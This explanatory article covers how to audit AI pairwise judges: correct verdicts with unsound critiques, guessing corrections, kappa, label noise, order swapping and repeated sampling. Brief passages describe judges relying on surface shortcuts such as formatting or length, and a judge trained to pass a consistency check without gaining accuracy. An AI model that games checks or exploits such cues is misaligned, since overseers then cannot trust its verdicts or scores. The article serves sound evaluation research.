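# Sound reasoning or lucky guessing: how to audit an AI judge that picks the better of two answers

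## What is a pairwise judge, and how can it be right without judging well?

A pairwise judge is a language model that reads a request and two answers to it, then picks the better answer. AI developers use these judges mostly when no simple program can check the answers, such as when deciding which of two messages to an upset friend is kinder, or which of two accounts of the French Revolution is more accurate. People can make these comparisons too, but their time is expensive, and training a model can take a very large number of comparisons.

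The judge's choice, A or B, is its verdict. Many judges also write out their reasons, which are the critique (some papers call them the "rationale" or "justification"). *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prints the prompt given to its judges. The model must act as an impartial judge of the answers that "Chatbot A" and "Chatbot B" gave to a user's question, and return a brief summary of its reasoning followed by a single letter. The prompt has no option to declare a tie or abstain, so a judge that cannot tell the two answers apart still has to name a winner.

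An evaluator scores a verdict by comparing it with the preference label, the recorded right choice for that pair. The judge's accuracy is the share of pairs on which verdict and label match. Many labels come from human raters, while others follow from how someone built the pair. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges at Meta on pairs built so that one answer was worse. The worse answer either missed the known solution to a mathematics problem or responded to a slightly altered version of an ordinary request.

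Developers use these verdicts to rank models and as rewards in training. To rank two models, they give both the same requests, have a judge pick the better answer each time, and compute a score from the wins. In training, a reward model rates answers for the training algorithm. The older kind, a scalar reward model, returns only a number for each answer. A generative reward model writes a critique before giving its judgment, so a pairwise judge becomes a generative reward model when its verdicts are used as rewards.

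In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at the same task, a rule scores each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts with above-average scores more likely. When developers train an assistant this way, the attempts are answers to a user's request, and the judge's comparisons supply the scores. Wang and colleagues, for example, run a double-elimination tournament among the answers to turn the judge's verdicts into a score for each answer. When developers train the judge itself, the attempts are critiques with verdicts attached, and the usual score is an outcome reward, which is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. This reward depends only on the verdict, but the algorithm adjusts the likelihood of the whole text, including the critique.

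### A right verdict with a poor reason

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with a user who writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. Answer A begins with sympathy, then gives three bullet points advising the user to take a deep breath and find a distraction tonight, leave the analysis until tomorrow, and remember that one bad moment doesn't define a career. Answer B explains that public speaking anxiety is a physiological response involving the amygdala, tells the user to practise more, and mentions exposure therapy.

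The judge correctly picks A. Its critique gives only one reason, that A's bulleted list breaks the advice into digestible chunks and is easier to scan than B's dense paragraph. Lai and colleagues compare this critique with a reference critique. The reference also favours A, but for a different reason, that A acknowledges the user's feelings while B is clinical and insensitive.

The judge's reason is partly true. A does have bullet points, though B, at three sentences, is hardly dense. But the bullet points don't determine which answer is better for this user. If someone put B's remarks about the amygdala into a bulleted list and rewrote A as ordinary prose, a judge that followed its stated reason would wrongly pick B.

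Formatting can be a legitimate reason in other cases, so the line is harder to draw than the example suggests. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the instructions NVIDIA gave its human raters. Raters were to weigh overall helpfulness first, correctness second and clarity third, and clarity includes sensible use of lists and tables. A minor difference in formatting justifies only the mildest preference, "slightly better". But if the user asked for a table and got a bulleted list, the answer failed to follow instructions, which is a more serious fault.

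A critique can also be plainly wrong. In an example from Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, a user asks for the main causes of the French Revolution. One answer names economic crisis, social inequality, Enlightenment ideas and the cost of France's part in the American war. The other mainly blames the weakness of Louis XVI. The judge correctly picks the first answer, but its critique describes both as factually correct and bases the choice on structure. The human who commented on the pair faulted the second answer for historical inaccuracy.

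Lai and colleagues call such cases "spurious correctness". A plainer name is "unsound success", meaning a correct verdict whose critique fails an audit. The auditor is the person or model that decides whether the critique is sound. Auditors may be strict or lenient, but audits have found unsound successes even among the strongest models.

### Coin flips, shortcuts and unspoken reasons

An unsound success shows that the critique was poor, but not how the judge reached the right letter. The judge could have done so in at least three quite different ways.

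The judge may have picked A by chance, with nothing in its processing of the two answers favouring A. This would be a lucky verdict. The judge would still have written a critique, because the prompt demands one whether or not the judge has any basis for its choice. A judge that guessed on every pair would be right about half the time and would be easy to spot. A more realistic judge handles the easy pairs competently and guesses on the hard ones, so its overall accuracy looks respectable even though some of its correct verdicts are lucky.

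The judge may instead have used a shortcut, a surface cue such as length or formatting that often coincides with the better answer without making it better. Unlike guesses, verdicts based on a shortcut can be perfectly repeatable, and they can be right far more than half the time as long as the cue coincides with quality. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA point out an almost pure case in RewardBench, a once-popular test of reward models. In its mathematics pairs, the better answer presents its result in a typeset box, and the worse one uses the heading "# Answer". A judge could do very well on those pairs by looking for the box, without checking a single calculation. The same habit would not help if both answers used a box, and it would pick the wrong answer if only that answer had one.

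A model can easily learn such shortcuts from labels, because a label records which answer won but not why. If most of the winning answers in a dataset happen to be detailed or polite, a model trained on the labels may favor detail and politeness even on requests where they are irrelevant. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba make this argument mainly about scalar reward models. They expect generative reward models to resist such shortcuts better, because a judge that has to write a critique must name criteria for the specific pair. But the criterion it names can itself be a shortcut, as in the presentation example, where the judge named bullet points.

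A more charitable reading is that the judge chose on good grounds and then wrote a critique that doesn't express them. In that case, A's warmth and B's coldness drove the verdict, and the sentence about digestible chunks is a stock phrase common in reviews. The judge would still choose the kinder answer after someone moved the bullet points. Its verdicts could be worth having even though its critiques would be of little use to a reader.

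The presentation example fits all three explanations, and one verdict and one critique aren't enough to tell them apart. Each explanation has different consequences. Random guessing adds noise to a score or a reward. A shortcut biases it consistently in one direction, and a model trained against that shortcut can learn to produce the cue. An unstated good reason causes neither problem. A high rate of unsound success is therefore a warning about a judge, but identifying what is wrong with it takes further evidence.

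### Two verdicts leave a lot of room for luck

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba argue that this problem is worse for judges than for, say, models that solve mathematics problems, because a judge chooses between only two letters. The solution to an open-ended mathematics problem might be 53, 8/5 or 2√3. A model that makes a mistake in its derivation will usually end up at some other number, so a correct final answer is strong evidence of a correct derivation.

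Suppose the derivation goes wrong on each of 1,000 mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If the resulting answers are spread evenly across that range, about one will be right by accident. But if a judge compares 1,000 pairs of answers and its critiques have no bearing on which answer is better, about 500 of its verdicts will be right.

Both halves of this are idealised. Faulty derivations don't spread evenly over the possible answers, since small whole numbers are common answers and two errors can cancel. Evidence is mixed on how often faulty derivations reach the right answer. When Wang and colleagues had a strong model compare solutions on the benchmark MATH-500 with reference solutions, they found very few right answers with invalid reasoning. *Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which reasoning models frequently reached correct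 answers through incorrect steps. For the judge, the one-in-two chance of being right assumes a critique that carries no information. A critique built on a good shortcut will be right more often, which makes unsound successes more common still.

People who build mathematics training sets already treat having few possible answers as a defect in a question. Albalak and colleagues removed multiple-choice, true/false and yes/no questions from their dataset because a model has a 25–50% chance of guessing the answer and would then be rewarded for bad reasoning. They found more than 117,000 multiple-choice questions in their source collections. They had a language model rewrite many of these as open-ended questions, and 47,010 of the rewritten questions passed the checks. The training set behind *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), about 49,000 mathematics problems, also leaves out multiple-choice and true/false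 questions. The filter in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) removes those too, along with any other questions that have few possible answers or very common answers, on the grounds that such questions teach a model to guess.

Wang and colleagues argue that pairwise judges cannot use this remedy, because choosing between two answers is the task itself. That seems right for the verdict, though developers can ask for a finer judgment than A or B. The NVIDIA team trained judges to give a six-step ranking (from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better") and a helpfulness score for each answer, with a penalty that grew with the distance from the human scores. This makes a lucky guess less likely to succeed, but the reward still depends only on a few small numbers and a check that the output has the right format.

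A judge's critique has a large answer space, unlike its choice of A or B. A judge that has not detected that one answer is kind and the other cold is unlikely to write so by accident. But a critique is much harder to grade than a letter, and one way to grade it is to compare it with a reference.

### HelpSteer3, a dataset with reasons attached

Most preference datasets contain only labels. HelpSteer3, which NVIDIA released in 2025, also contains the raters' written reasons, and both the Alibaba team and Lai and colleagues build on it. It has 40,476 pairs of answers, written by 17 language models in response to real users' requests. Of these pairs, 18,638 cover general requests, 8,857 cover programming, 8,063 cover languages other than English, and 4,918 cover science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

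Three to five people independently rated each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and justified their score in one or two sentences. They could use a search engine to check facts but were not allowed to use language models. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part. Raters needed a relevant degree for the science subset, work experience as software engineers for the programming subset, and fluency in the language for the multilingual subset. The general subset had no such requirement, so the label "expert" applies to a little over half of the dataset.

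Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA gave each pair one label by taking the three scores that agreed best and rounding their average. They discarded the pair if those three scores differed by more than two points. Agreement among the remaining scores is high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 would be perfect), partly because the filtering had already removed outliers and heavily disputed pairs. Kappa measures only whether the scores agree, and two raters can both choose −2 but give unrelated reasons for it.

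The reasons are short, averaging 215 characters. Wang and colleagues searched them for keywords and found terms related to correctness in 49.4% and terms related to coherence in 49.5%. The coherence terms include "bulleted", "format" and "list", so human raters mention layout as well.

A record on the page for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* dataset shows what such reasons can look like. A user wants a program that reverses the order of the words in a text, reverses the letters of each word, and then inserts the word's first letter between each pair of letters. The first program does all of this, although it takes the first letter from the reversed word. The second never inserts anything. The three raters gave −1, −3 and −2, for a label of −2. They were right to prefer the first program but, like the judge with the unspoken good reason, they explained little. One wrote only that it "needs some improvements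 but is closer to the expected result". Another praised it for following the instruction accurately and thoroughly. The third noted that the second program missed part of the requirement, but didn't name the part.

HelpSteer3 has a companion set of longer comments, with two to ten sentences on each answer separately. In that set, a reviewer does identify the missing insertion. But one reviewer calls the first program's code fully correct, while another counts its choice of letter as a mistake.

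## How much of a judge's accuracy could be luck?

Suppose a judge picks the better answer on 750 of 1,000 pairs. If it guessed at random on all 250 pairs it got wrong, it probably guessed on about 500 pairs in total, because about half of random guesses are right. So about 250 of its 750 correct verdicts were lucky, and on the other 500 or so it identified the better answer without guessing.

This is the know-or-guess model, which comes from the theory of educational testing. The model assumes that a judge knows the better answer on a share k of the pairs and flips a fair coin on all the others. Its accuracy, a, is the share it knows plus half of the share it guesses:

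a = k + (1 − k)/2

Rearranging gives k = 2a − 1. The lucky verdicts are half of the guesses, (1 − k)/2, which equals 1 − a. A judge therefore has about as many lucky verdicts as errors, and the lucky ones make up (1 − a)/a of its correct verdicts.

| Accuracy | Share of pairs the judge knows | Lucky share of its correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10% | 82% |
| 0.65 | 30% | 54% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 33% |
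| 0.85 | 70% | 18% |
| 0.90 | 80% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 5% |

### A correction from the 1920s

Schools met the same problem when they began to use true-false questions. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023), a review of 258 sources, traces the first correction for guessing to McCall, who in 1920 subtracted the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. For the judge above, that gives 750 − 250 = 500, the number of pairs it judged without guessing. In 1924 Holzinger extended the rule to questions with n options. A guesser gets, on average, n − 1 wrong answers for every right one, so each wrong answer subtracts only 1/(n − 1) of a point.

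Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026) still use the model in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, where they simulate exams with five-option questions and give each student a probability of k + (1 − k)/5 of answering correctly.

Kanzow and colleagues nevertheless advise examiners not to deduct points. One reason is that students can leave a question blank, so a penalty for wrong answers makes the score depend partly on their willingness to take risks. That doesn't matter for a judge that has to name a winner on every pair. Another criticism is that the correction leaves the ranking unchanged when everyone answers every question. Pink and colleagues confirmed this in their simulations, where the same students passed under all three scoring rules once the pass mark was adjusted for each rule. This criticism also applies to judges, because the judge with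 the higher accuracy on the same pairs also has the higher 2a − 1. The correction is useful for interpreting a single score or comparing scores from tests with different numbers of options.

### Judges that half know, and judges that are misled

The main objection to the model is that people usually have partial knowledge of an answer. *A Family of Sequential Item Response Models for Multiple-Choice, Multiple-Attempt Test Items* gives the example of a student who has ruled out all but two options and so has a 50% chance of being right, however many options there were at the start.

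A pairwise judge can't eliminate one answer without settling the question, so partial knowledge can only make it lean toward one of them. Such a judge might find weak evidence on every pair and be right 75% of the time, without ever guessing at random or being certain. Under the model, it would know half of the pairs and guess on the rest, which gives the right accuracy but the wrong mechanism. For a judge like this, the "lucky share" measures how far its accuracy falls short of knowledge, not how many guesses it made.

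The model also counts every error as a failed guess, but a judge can be confidently wrong. Suppose it is misled on a share m of the pairs, can identify the better answer on a share k, and flips a coin on the rest. Then 2a − 1 equals k − m, and lucky successes make up 1 − a − m of all pairs. If 100 of the first judge's 250 errors came from being misled, the other 150 were failed flips, so it had about 150 lucky successes, or 20% of its correct verdicts instead of 33%. So (1 − a)/a is best read as a ceiling on the share of correct verdicts that came from coin flips. If an audit finds a clearly larger share of unsound successes, coin flips can't explain all of them.

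Some judges are misled often enough to score below chance. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built pairs in which one answer contains a planted error, including 139 pairs that they made especially subtle. On the 39 of these where the error was a plausible but invented fact, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini picked the correct answer only 26.9% of the time (95% confidence interval 15% to 38%). The formula gives 2 × 0.269 − 1 = −0.46. The share of pairs known can't be negative, but read as k − m, the result means that the judge was misled on at least 46% of the pairs. Perhaps the invented detail made the false answer look better informed.

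Guesses may also be lopsided. For example, a judge that can't tell which answer is better might always pick A. If A is better in half of the pairs, its guesses are still right half the time and the formula holds. But if A is better in 70% of pairs, the judge scores 70%, and the formula wrongly implies that it knows 40% of the answers.

### Cohen's kappa

Many studies correct for chance with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters. Here the raters are the judge and the labels. If a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, then

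kappa = (a − c)/(1 − c)

The value of c is the share of A labels times the share of A verdicts, plus the same product for B. This is how often verdict and label would match if the judge still picked A and B at the same rates but without regard to the content of each pair. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

When half of the labels are A and half are B, c is 0.5 however often the judge picks A. For example, if the judge also picks A half the time, c is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Kappa is then (a − 0.5)/0.5, or 2a − 1, which equals k in the know-or-guess model.

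In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) computed both raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks. RewardBench has pairs in which one answer is the accepted winner. JudgeBench (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) has 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers to hard questions, with one objectively correct answer in each pair. MT-Bench records human preferences between chatbots' answers and allows ties.

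On the two benchmarks without ties, the kappas are close to 2a − 1, usually a little below, where a is the judge's rate of agreement with the labels. GPT-5.4 agreed with 94.0% of RewardBench's labels and had a kappa of 0.879, compared with 0.880 from the formula. GPT-4o agreed with 66.7% of JudgeBench's labels and had a kappa of 0.309, compared with 0.334 from the formula. A judge that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would also agree with about two-thirds of the labels.

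Norman and colleagues call the gap between raw agreement and kappa "kappa deflation". It averages 38.6 percentage points on MT-Bench, about 24 on JudgeBench and about 10 on RewardBench. They attribute the differences to how the labels are distributed, but a simpler explanation for the last two is that the judges make fewer mistakes on RewardBench than on JudgeBench. With two balanced options and raw agreement a, kappa is 2a − 1, so the gap is 1 − a, which is the error rate. The 21 judges were wrong on about 21% of JudgeBench pairs and 9% of RewardBench pairs on average, which accounts for most of both gaps.

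The MT-Bench gap is harder to interpret and probably exaggerates the role of luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Correcting for chance alone wouldn't lower 0.849 that far. It would give 0.77 if chance agreement is one in three, and 0.70 if it is one in two. The raw figure leaves out pairs that the human rater called a tie, whereas kappa apparently includes them. If so, part of the gap comes from disagreement about what counts as a tie.

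*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of AI judges in medicine, contains a similar misreading. It cites a study with a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 as an example of what happens when one rating category dominates. But a raw agreement of 0.80 would give a kappa of 0.60 even with two perfectly balanced categories.

Kappa breaks down when one label dominates. RewardBench's standard loading code for generative judges always puts the winning answer in position A. Every label is then A, so the judge's agreement with the labels and the agreement expected by chance both equal the share of pairs on which it picks A, and kappa is 0 however good the judge is. Norman and colleagues had predicted kappas of at most 0.05 on this benchmark. After randomising the positions, they found values from 0.616 to 0.898.

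Less extreme imbalance also distorts kappa. *Measuring agreement between decision support reminders* compared two sources of automated reminders for doctors. For one reminder, the sources agreed on more than 92% of cases, but kappa was only 0.10. An adjusted kappa that removes the effect of lopsided categories was 0.85. For two categories, this adjusted kappa equals 2a − 1, where a is the proportion of cases on which the sources agree.

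Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue against using kappa when the true labels are known, and prefer Youden's J, a statistic from diagnostic testing. For a pairwise judge, J is the share of pairs on which it says A when A is better, minus the share on which it says A when B is better. A judge that always says A gets 100% − 100% = 0, whatever the mix of labels. Under the know-or-guess model, J equals k even if all the guesses go to one side, because those guesses add the same amount to both shares. Collot and colleagues developed their argument for judges that grade one answer at a time, and consider plain accuracy suitable for pairs because pairwise labels are naturally balanced. The RewardBench case shows that someone still has to randomise the order of the answers to get that balance.

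They also show how guessing affects comparisons between models, and their algebra applies to pairs too. Suppose one model gives the better answer on 70% of requests. A judge with 75% accuracy will report a win rate of 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60%. Since k is 0.5, the model's lead over 50% shrinks by half.

### Wrong labels make a good judge look like a guesser

So far the labels have all been right. Suppose instead that a share e of them is wrong, and that the errors have nothing to do with what the judge finds difficult. On a pair where the judge knows the better answer, it matches the label with probability 1 − e. When it guesses, it still matches half the time, because a coin flip is equally likely to match a right label and a wrong one. So

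a = k(1 − e) + (1 − k)/2

and therefore k = (2a − 1)/(1 − 2e).

If all of the labels are right, a judge that matches 78.4% of them identifies the better answer without guessing in 56.8% of the pairs, and about 28% of its matching verdicts are lucky guesses. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the same judge identifies the better answer without guessing in 0.568/0.8 = 71% of the pairs. It guesses on the other 29%, and half of those guesses match the label. These lucky matches make up 14.5% of all pairs, or about 18% of the judge's matching verdicts.

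An extreme case shows why the correction matters. A judge that never makes a mistake, tested on 1,000 pairs of which 100 have the wrong label, scores 90%. The uncorrected model counts those 100 disagreements as failed guesses, which implies another 100 successful ones, although the judge never guessed. The score alone can't distinguish this judge from one that guesses on a fifth of the pairs and is tested with perfect labels.

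To use the correction, an evaluator has to estimate e, for instance by having experts carefully relabel a random sample. A small sample leaves that estimate uncertain. If the experts find 20 wrong labels among 200, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 14%, and the lucky share for the judge above anywhere from about 13% to 23%. A high score also limits e, because k can't exceed 1 and so e can't exceed 1 − a. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 96.4% of JudgeBench's labels in the tests by Norman and colleagues, so if the judge's errors and the labels' errors are independent, no more than about 4% of those labels can be wrong.

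That condition often fails. Tan and colleagues warn that human raters facing hard questions may favour the longer or more plausible answer over the correct one. A judge with the same weakness will agree with the raters' mistakes, so its measured accuracy will be too high instead of too low. The correction would then overstate the judge's knowledge even further.

Automatic labels have their own errors. When Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench, simple text matching marked some correct answers as wrong because of their format. They had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers again and dropped those on which the two checks disagreed. Without this step, some pairs would have contained two correct answers, with the one in the expected format labelled as better. Those labels would have penalised judges that relied only on correctness and rewarded judges that responded to formatting.

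### Which scores can be told from 50%?

A judge that flips a coin will rarely score exactly 50%. Its score on N pairs has a standard error of 0.5/√N, or 2.7 points on JudgeBench's 350 pairs, so about 95% of such judges would score between 44.8% and 55.2%. A judge has to score above that range before the usual statistical test rules out coin flipping. The threshold is much higher on parts of the benchmark, because they have fewer pairs.

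| Test set | Pairs | Standard error for a coin flipper | Score that a judge must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, coding | 42 | 7.7 points | 65.1% |
| JudgeBench, mathematics | 56 | 6.7 points | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 98 | 5.1 points | 59.9% |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 154 | 4.0 points | 57.9% |
| JudgeBench, all | 350 | 2.7 points | 55.2% |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | 0.9 points | 51.8% |

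These thresholds apply when a judge gives one verdict per pair. About one in forty judges guessing at random would exceed them, so one score slightly above the threshold means little in a long table of weak judges. All 21 judges in the study by Norman and colleagues easily cleared the JudgeBench threshold. The lowest score was 64.5%, from Qwen 3 8B, a small open model.

Showing that a judge isn't guessing on every pair is much easier than measuring how often it guesses. Since k = 2a − 1, any error in a doubles in k. A judge that scores 65% on 350 pairs has a confidence interval of roughly 60% to 70%. It might therefore judge anywhere from 20% to 40% of the pairs without guessing, and lucky guesses might make up anywhere from 43% to 67% of its correct picks.

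A score close to 50% doesn't prove that a judge is guessing. On all 139 of Li and colleagues' subtle pairs, GPT-4o-mini scored 51.1%, with an interval of 44% to 59%, which is consistent with guessing. But it scored 26.9% on the 39 pairs with invented facts and 51.7% on the 30 pairs in which the worse answer left out an important qualification, which leaves about 64% on the other 70. So the judge did better than chance on some kinds of error and much worse than chance on another, and the two roughly cancelled out.

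### Ties, four answers and other formats

With n options, one of them correct, a judge that guesses at random scores 1/n on average. The know-or-guess model then gives k = (na − 1)/(n − 1), and the lucky share of correct verdicts is (1 − a)/((n − 1)a). At a given accuracy, this share shrinks as the number of options grows.

| Format | Score from guessing alone | Score of a judge that knows half | Lucky share at 75% accuracy |
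|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| A, B or tie, guessed evenly | 33% | 67% | 17% |
| Best of four answers | 25% | 62.5% | 11% |

A score of 65% on a best-of-four test is thus better evidence of knowledge than 70% on a two-answer test, because it corresponds to a k of 0.53 rather than 0.40. Partial knowledge complicates the comparison. A judge that can always rule out two of the four answers, but can't choose between the other two, scores 50%. The formula then gives a k of 0.33, as if the judge knew a third of the answers, when it never knows any.

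Ties make the baseline harder to determine. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare two versions of a chatbot's answer that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. The raters could choose A, B or a tie, and eight leading models then tried to predict their choices. The best scores were 48.1% when the advertisement had a "sponsored" label and 50.3% when it didn't. Random guessing would be right about half the time with two options, but only a third of the time with three. A model could therefore get these scores by knowing about 22% and 25% of the answers, respectively, and guessing the rest, in which case roughly half of its correct predictions would be luck.

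Even this assumes that the judge spreads its guesses evenly over the three options. If 45% of the human labels were ties, a judge that always answered "tie" would score 45% without reading anything. So the baseline for such a test should be at least the share of its most common label. If the test leaves out pairs that humans called a tie, as MT-Bench scores usually do, the baseline also depends on how often the judge says "tie". On the remaining pairs, a guesser that never says it scores 50%, while one that says it a third of the time scores 33%.

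The scoring rule can also change the baseline. Tan and colleagues have the judge compare each JudgeBench pair in both orders, and count the pair as correct if both verdicts are right, or if one is right and the other is a tie. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25% if it never said "tie", and at most 33% if it sometimes did. One GPT-4o judge's score of 50.9% was therefore well above chance, although Tan and colleagues describe it as no better than random guessing.

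### How many verdicts were lucky, but not which

For the judge that got 750 of 1,000 pairs right, the model estimates about 250 lucky verdicts, give or take 20 or so from the randomness of the flips. It can't identify which ones were lucky because it uses only the total score. It therefore assigns every correct verdict the same one-in-three chance of being lucky, even on pairs that any competent judge would get right.

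Splitting the pairs by difficulty shows somewhat more precisely which correct verdicts are likely to be lucky. Suppose the judge scores 95% on the easier 500 pairs and 55% on the harder 500. The model then estimates 25 lucky verdicts among the 475 correct ones on the easy pairs, and 225 among the 275 on the hard pairs. The total is still 250, but a correct verdict has about a 5% chance of being lucky on an easy pair and an 82% chance on a hard one. Splitting the pairs further would make the groups smaller and the sampling errors larger, and the model would still give only a probability for each verdict.

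Shortcuts are a bigger problem, because the formula can't detect them at all. A second judge that always picks the longer answer, on a test where the longer answer is better in 75% of pairs, would also get 750 of 1,000 right. The formula would give it the same k of 0.5 and the same 250 lucky verdicts, but this judge doesn't know the better answer in any of the pairs, and it never guesses at random. If the longer answer were better in only 40% of pairs, the judge's accuracy would drop to 40%.

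## Do swapping the order and asking again expose guessing?

The judge that always picks the longer answer and the one that guesses on half of the pairs have the same accuracy, but they would respond differently if asked again. An evaluator can swap the two answers and ask again, or send the identical prompt several times, and check whether the verdict changes. Both tests require only extra verdicts, and neither involves the critique.

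The usual score for the swap test is position-consistent accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the better answer in both orders. A judge that flips a fresh coin each time scores 25%. A judge that always picks "A" scores zero, because it picks the better answer in only one of the two orders. The know-or-guess judge is right in both orders on the share k of pairs it knows and on a quarter of the rest, so it scores k + (1 − k)/4. At a single-order accuracy of 75%, k is 0.5 and the score is 62.5%.

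| Judge | Average over both orders | Right in both | Verdict changes | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin on every pair | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Always says "A" | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Knows half, flips a coin on the rest | 75% | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Knows half, says "A" on the rest | 75% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Leans the right way on every pair, right 75% of the time | 75% | 56% | 38% | 6% |
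| Picks the longer answer, which is better in 75% of pairs | 75% | 75% | 0% | 25% |

The last four judges have the same average. If the verdict on a pair changes between orders, one verdict is right and the other is wrong, so the pair adds half a point whatever caused the change. Averaging over orders is still sensible for ranking models, because neither model benefits from its position. But the average doesn't show how the judge got its score. Reporting the two orders separately doesn't necessarily help, because a judge that always says "A" scores 50% in each order when the labels are balanced.

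The flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes, is more informative. For a know-or-guess judge, it equals the error rate, since both are (1 − k)/2. A flip rate well below the error rate means that many errors persist when the order is swapped, which random guessing can't explain. A flip rate above the error rate suggests that the judge favours a position or has only a weak preference on many pairs.

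### What happens when real judges see both orders

Whitehouse and colleagues tested their J1 judges and several others on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of about 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions. The table compares their results with the both-order score that the know-or-guess model predicts from each judge's average accuracy.

| Judge | Average accuracy | Right in both orders | Know-or-guess prediction | Verdict changes |
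|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no judge training | 54.4% | 30.2% | 31.6% | 44.1% |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 52.7% | 37.3% | 29.1% | 25.7% |
| J1 8B, trained on both orders | 58.8% | 39.1% | 38.2% | 36.8% |
| J1 8B, rewarded for consistency | 58.3% | 43.9% | 37.5% | 28.7% |
| J1 70B, trained on both orders | 72.6% | 61.2% | 58.9% | 21.9% |

The untrained Llama model's results are much like those of a judge that is always right on 9% of the pairs and guesses on the others. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same data as J1, has an average even closer to 50%, but it isn't guessing at random. Its verdict changed on only a quarter of the pairs, and it was wrong both times on roughly a third. Its preferences are fairly consistent but have little to do with which answer is correct.

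The fourth row shows what can happen when developers train a judge to pass the swap test. This version of J1 earned a reward only if it was right in both orders. Its flip rate was eight points lower than that of the version given ordinary training on both orders, but its average accuracy was almost the same. Among the pairs where its verdict stopped flipping, the judge was now right in both orders on some and wrong in both on others. A low flip rate is therefore weaker evidence of competence in a judge trained this way.

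The position a judge favours can also vary by task. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined pairs of text summaries on which the order affected the verdict. On 908 such pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second 794 times and whichever came first once; the rest fit neither pattern. GPT-4o-mini also mostly chose the second. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini favoured the first text in 97% of its inconsistent verdicts on readability, but in 3% of those on student essays. An evaluator therefore can't measure a judge's position bias on one task and use it to correct the judge's verdicts on another.

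### Asking the same question again

Asking repeatedly can distinguish two judges that have the same accuracy in a single trial. Suppose one has a 75% chance of being right on each pair, while the other knows the better answer in half of the pairs and flips a coin on the rest. If each gives 11 independent verdicts per pair and the majority decides, the first judge's accuracy rises to about 97%. The second stays at 75%, because the majority of its 11 coin flips is still right only half the time.

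Whitehouse and colleagues found that taking the most common of 32 verdicts from each J1 judge, instead of a single verdict, raised accuracy on PPE Correctness from 59.2% to 61.9% for the 8B model and from 72.9% to 73.7% for the 70B model. Such small gains suggest that few of the errors were chance mistakes on questions the judge would usually get right. The comparison is imperfect because the single verdict came from greedy decoding, which already removes most of the randomness by taking the most likely next word at each step.

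Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. The pairs were deliberately close, with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and the other from the larger GPT-4o. The flip rate here is the share of a judge's verdicts on a pair that differ from its most common verdict on that pair. A judge that flipped a coin would average about 44%, because 50 flips rarely split exactly in half.

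The two judges' flip rates averaged 13.6%. The mean was 2.9% on about half of the questions and 23.6% on the other half. Each judge exceeded 20% on eight questions. The highest rate was 56%, for GPT-4.1-mini on a reasoning task. A rate above 50% is possible only because the judges could also declare a tie, though Yagubyan describes this one as worse than a fair 50/50 split.

The experiment randomised the order of the answers across the 50 trials, so its flip rate combines order effects with random variation. The experiment also doesn't isolate position bias. On 21 of the 29 questions, GPT-4o-mini usually preferred answer A, which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for the first position. But GPT-4o-mini had also written answer A, so it may have preferred its own work, as Yagubyan acknowledges.

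A single verdict matched the judge's 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time. Reaching 95% took 11 verdicts on average, and on the less stable half of the questions even 50 weren't enough. These figures measure how quickly the judge's verdicts converge on its own majority. The paper's estimate of 13.6 "incorrect outcomes" per 100 questions is misleading because the study never established which answers were better.

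### Perfect repetition can hide an arbitrary choice

Many evaluators set a judge's temperature to zero, which makes its word choices less random. In Yagubyan's study, this cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. But the setting gives the judge no new information about the answers. If the judge has no good basis for choosing, a temperature of zero mostly makes it repeat the same arbitrary choice.

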